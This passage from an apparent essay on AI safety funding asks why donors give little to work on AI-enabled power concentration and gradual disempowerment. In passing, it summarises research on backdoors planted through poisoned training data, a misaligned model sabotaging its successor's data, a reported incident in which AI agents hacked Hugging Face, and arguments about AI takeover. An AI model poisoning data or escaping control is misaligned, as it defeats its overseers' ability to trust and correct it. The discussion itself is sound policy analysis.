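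| Year | Confirmed direct grants, all funders | Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants | Direct grants per $1,000 of technical grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $0 | $46 million | $0 |
| 2025 | $553,840 | $157 million | $3.53 |

The confirmed direct grants rose from zero, but technical safety grants at a single funder rose by $111 million, about 200 times as much. Even if the newer risks were getting more attention in 2025, most of the new money in AI safety was going elsewhere. Some of it may have paid for adjacent research, such as backdoor detection.

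It is too early to calculate shares for 2026. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's adjacent grant is public, but the results of Longview's and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds do not appear to be. The totals are also likely to be much larger. The total on Longview's website rose by $177 million between the end of 2025 and June, and the bulletin's compiler doubled that figure to guess that Longview will direct about $350 million this year.

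Longview's call could make it the largest known funder of direct work on power concentration. A rough guess based on Longview's usual grant sizes is that the round will total between $1.2 million and $24 million, and even the low end would be twice the amount confirmed for 2025. That range is 0.3% to 7% of $350 million, so Longview could greatly increase the field's funding and still spend nearly all of its money on other things.

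The bulletin's guess is that Coefficient Giving will give $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, two and a half times its public total for 2025. This is hard to reconcile with Berger's warning in March that its AI giving might not rise dramatically. If the guess is right, Coefficient Giving would have to spend $10 million on these risks this year to bring them to 1% of its AI grants. That is more than the generous count's total for all the funders in 2025.

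## Why statements and grants may differ

No large AI safety donor appears to have publicly explained why it gives so little to work on power concentration and gradual disempowerment. A shortage of applicants probably accounts for some of the gap, but Coefficient Giving has opened a call for proposals in another young field. A donor might also think misalignment research already covers these risks, or that misalignment matters far more. It might fear political trouble or worry that its grants would do harm.

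### Too soon, or too few applicants

The main papers came out in 2025, and donors then need time to hire staff, write calls for proposals and assess applications. In its 2026 call, Longview Philanthropy described the field as "nascent" and said too few people worked on it directly. It also told applicants that it had the resources to back ambitious work, which suggests it expected to run short of good proposals before money.

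Coefficient Giving's technical safety grants more than tripled in 2025, the year it issued a detailed call for proposals. That seems to count against this explanation, but the call could draw on people who had spent years training to work on misalignment. A call on power concentration would reach far fewer specialists.

Coefficient Giving's 2026 call on global health is a fairer comparison. Few people can have specialised in how advanced AI should change health spending in poor countries, but Coefficient Giving still opened the call. According to Arizona State University, it listed new organisations among the things it might support. It was presumably counting on health economists and policy experts to take up a new question, as constitutional lawyers and historians of coups could do for power concentration.

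Forethought's case also counts against a shortage of applicants as the explanation. Forethought already existed and wanted money, and Coefficient Giving recommended it, but Good Ventures turned it down. The explanation is more convincing for gradual disempowerment, because donors can't fund a plan that nobody has devised yet.

### One set of safeguards for both risks

A donor may see no need for a separate budget if the same safeguards work against rogue AI and disloyal executives. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a report on secret tampering with AI models, put company insiders and misaligned AI agents on the same list of attackers, along with nation states and terrorist organisations. They recommend four kinds of defence:

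- securing the computers on which developers train and run their models
- checking training data and recording where it came from
- testing finished models for hidden behaviour
- monitoring models in use, so that operators can block harmful actions even if the tests missed something

These defences can work against both people and AIs. A misaligned model that helped build its successor might slip harmful examples into the training data, just as an employee might. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers needed only 250 malicious documents to plant a backdoor in models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

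Preventing coups could also make an AI takeover less likely. Someone who wanted a secretly loyal model would have to train it to deceive auditors, and might then lose control of it.

Much alignment research aims to make AI do what people ask, which could also help somebody seize power. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that many current techniques have this drawback. For example, developers can use them to replace a model's original goals with their own. Safety researchers often want AI to be "corrigible", meaning people can correct it, but whoever controls a corrigible system can also redirect it.

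Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung admit that this is speculative and think some forms of alignment could avoid the problem. They are more hopeful about research that keeps a model's behaviour stable when someone tries to trick it. But they warn that a government would face this trade-off if it greatly increased funding for alignment research, and the same should apply to a donor.

The safeguards that work against both risks still need funding. Banerjee and Aarne consider all four underdeveloped and doubt that companies have enough commercial reason to develop them further, so they want the US government to help. Other remedies have little to do with misalignment. If a president openly orders the army to buy weapons that obey only him, there is no hidden loyalty for an audit to find, so courts and legislators have to stop him.

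### Ranking misalignment higher

A donor can take the newer risks seriously but think misalignment is more likely, more harmful or easier to prevent. 80,000 Hours still ranks AI takeover first, and Hadshar says it is hard to tell how solvable power concentration is because so few people have tried to address it.

Recent events may have strengthened this view. In July 2026 a swarm of AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Smith (2026) reports in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* that OpenAI then turned to Redwood Research, a group that Coefficient Giving helped to start and still funds. A donor could reasonably conclude that AI systems were already escaping control and that its misalignment grants were proving useful. The attack is much weaker evidence that AI could take over permanently.

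People also disagree about which kind of takeover would be worse. In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that AI systems will probably live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. He says current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest than most people. But neither ruler would be a random choice. In Forethought's newsletter edition, he adds that an AI takeover would suggest that attempts to align the AI had failed, while a person who seized the world would probably be less moral than average.

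A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that people who had discussed the question earlier mostly concluded that a human takeover would probably be better than an AI takeover. Another commenter, on *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar's announcement of her article, argued that people's selfish wants are limited, so a ruler with the resources of whole galaxies could satisfy his own and still make everyone else rich. This offers little reassurance if the ruler enjoys cruelty or wants to punish his enemies.

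The calculation below shows how a donor might combine these judgments. The 10% likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years comes from The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a summary of an interview with Davidson. That figure may be too high for a takeover of the whole world. The other inputs are invented.

| | AI takeover | Human takeover |
|---|---|---|
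| Assumed chance | 20% | 10% |
| Assumed harm if it happens | 100 | 50 |
| Assumed share of the risk removed by doubling the spending | 5% | 1% |
| Expected harm removed by doubling the spending | 1 | 0.05 |
| Assumed yearly spending now | $400 million | $10 million |
| Expected harm removed per extra $100 million, at that rate | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The first three rows cover scale and tractability, and they favour work on AI takeover by 20 to 1. The spending row covers neglectedness. So little money goes to preventing human takeovers that the next dollar does twice as much good there.

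If each further doubling of spending removes the same share of the risk, donors should move money until the ratio of spending on preventing AI takeovers to spending on preventing human takeovers is also 20 to 1. They would then spend about $19.5 million of the $410 million, or just under 5%, on preventing human takeovers. If a human takeover would be as bad as an AI takeover, that share rises to 9%. If doubling the spending would remove only 0.25% of the risk of human takeover, the share falls to about 1%, and donors are already spending too much on preventing human takeovers.

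By the same rule, giving the newer risks less than 2% of the total makes sense only if the case for misalignment work is about 50 times as strong. A donor could hold this strong view by thinking misalignment is five times as likely, twice as bad and five times as easy to reduce. The rule applies to donors as a group, so one donor could sensibly specialise in misalignment if others covered the newer risks. Coefficient Giving can't rely much on others to do so, because it provides most of the field's money.

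### Politics and the law

American charities cannot legally support or oppose candidates for office. Longview Philanthropy excludes proposals that are partisan or that aim to influence elections, and it warns applicants that others could misinterpret or politicise their work.

Even careful work on power concentration could harm a donor's other grantees. Suppose a law professor publishes a paper arguing that presidents should not have sole command of autonomous weapons. She may have meant every future president, but the current one may take it as an attack. If her donor also funds groups that need the administration's cooperation to test AI models for safety, those groups could lose that cooperation.

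Longview plans to concentrate on democracies because it thinks it has much less chance of affecting how authoritarian governments use AI. Its grantees will therefore often criticise governments that other AI safety groups are trying to advise.

But charities can legally publish research, educate the public, sue governments and do a limited amount of lobbying. Work on checks and balances also need not favour a party, since a rule that restrains this president will restrain the next one too. Politics might explain why a donor avoids watchdogs and constitutional lawyers, but it is a poor explanation for a lack of grants to computer scientists who look for secret loyalties in AI systems, because such loyalties should worry politicians of every party.

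### Central control or wide access

Some donors may avoid funding this work because they fear their grants would make things worse. A detailed study of how to seize a country with AI could give somebody the idea. If several powerful people became convinced that their rivals were planning a coup, one of them might act first. Protecting against one group can also strengthen another. For example, closer government supervision of AI companies can give officials more control over the companies' models.

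The choice between central control and wide access is especially difficult. If a company shares its best AI widely, its executives lose the exclusive access that would help them take power. But terrorists might use the same AI to design a biological weapon. If governments restrict access to prevent that, they might abuse the power they need to enforce the restriction. The single multinational project discussed at Forethought would involve the same trade-off.

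Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes how safety measures might lead to centralisation. He now works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. He is not very worried about regulation within a country, because the regulator doesn't have to own any AI. America's aviation regulator, for example, certifies aircraft without building them, and manufacturers still compete.

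He thinks this would be much harder between rival countries. Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will build a more powerful model until an international body has approved it. Inspectors may need to see how an American model works to judge whether it is safe. The Americans will worry that some inspectors are passing its secrets to China, and the Chinese will have the same worry about their own models. The two countries could share all their secrets, but the one in the lead would give up its advantage. Otherwise they might combine their projects, or one might become strong enough to impose the rules on the other. Either outcome would concentrate power.

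Restricting computer chips would not be enough to sustain a long pause in AI development, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor researchers as well as data centres, and Carlsmith finds that degree of surveillance frightening. He suggests limiting such powers by dividing them among several independent bodies, setting expiry dates and requiring transparency.

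Donors can avoid some of these choices by funding measures that help against one danger without worsening the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call these "uniform improvements". Their examples include less competition to build AI quickly, independent risk assessments before a company releases a model, and clear legal liability for harm. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar suggests publishing who is using which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power. Grants for such work would look like ordinary AI governance grants in a donor's records, so some of the apparent gap may come from donors choosing projects that help with several risks.

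### Would halting superintelligence solve both problems?

Some people think donors should try to stop anyone from building superintelligence, instead of preparing separately for each danger. *Pausing AI Is the Best Answer to Post-Alignment Problems* argues that solving alignment would still leave coups, gradual disempowerment, mass unemployment and other problems, any one of which could ruin the future, and that a global pause would give people more time to work on all of them. A donor who agreed might give heavily to campaigns for a pause and nothing to a programme on power concentration, while believing its money addressed that risk too.

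David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, founded an organisation called Evitable to end the race to superintelligence. He wants governments to do most of the enforcement, according to Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*. *Keep The Future Human*, an online essay, proposes not building AGI or superintelligence while continuing to develop more limited AI tools. It acknowledges that power concentration would remain "a real concern".

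Hadshar raised a related objection when a commenter on *New 80k problem profile* proposed a ban. She doubted that concentrating power dangerously would require superintelligence. If less advanced AI is enough, as it may be for autonomous weapons, a ban would have to cover it too and might have to start quite soon.

The other difficulty is enforcement. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, part of a website that advocates a ban, argues that governments already regulate many things, and that prohibiting one more technology would no more lead to totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. This is a good answer to fears about an ordinary national ban, but it is less reassuring about the international surveillance that worries Carlsmith, because inspectors can find missile silos more easily than they can find a few researchers improving an algorithm.

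The most common objection to a pause is that governments will never agree to one. Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate how strong the incentives to race are. In one of his examples, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. The country has good reason to race if it expects its rival to race, but if the rival holds back, racing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points. Both countries could therefore prefer to wait if they trusted each other to do so and agreed about the danger. He expects a pause of a few years to be more feasible than one lasting decades.

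People would have to use even a short pause to strengthen courts, write rules for military AI and find hidden loyalties, and few would be ready to do that unless donors had funded them beforehand.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something different about how a donor will behave.

| If the main reason is | We should expect the donor to |
|---|---|
| Too few applicants | Fund nearly every good proposal, and give much more as people enter the field |
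| Shared safeguards | Prefer audits and security to research on obedience, and have auditors look for loyalty to a company's own executives |
| Higher priority for misalignment | Turn down good proposals on power concentration even when it has money to spare |
| Politics | Fund technical research but avoid work on sitting governments, or support such work privately |
| Fear of doing harm | Make small grants, supervise them closely and avoid publishing detailed coup scenarios |
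| Hope for a halt | Give heavily to campaigns for a pause, and perhaps to research on how to enforce one safely |

Longview could provide some of this evidence by reporting how many 2026 applications it received, how many it found good enough and how many it funded. To use invented figures, if it received 300 proposals, found 12 good enough and funded them all, the field would seem to lack good applicants. If it found 60 good enough but funded only 12, money or priorities would be the more likely limit.

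The evidence rules out some explanations for particular donors. Longview's separate call shows that it doesn't consider shared safeguards enough. The Future of Life Institute funded an index of authoritarian AI risk that will cover mature democracies, so it did not avoid the work for political reasons. Good Ventures' decision not to fund Forethought is harder to interpret. Good Ventures may have given misalignment higher priority, been politically cautious or afraid of doing harm, or disliked Forethought's other research, and only Good Ventures can say which.
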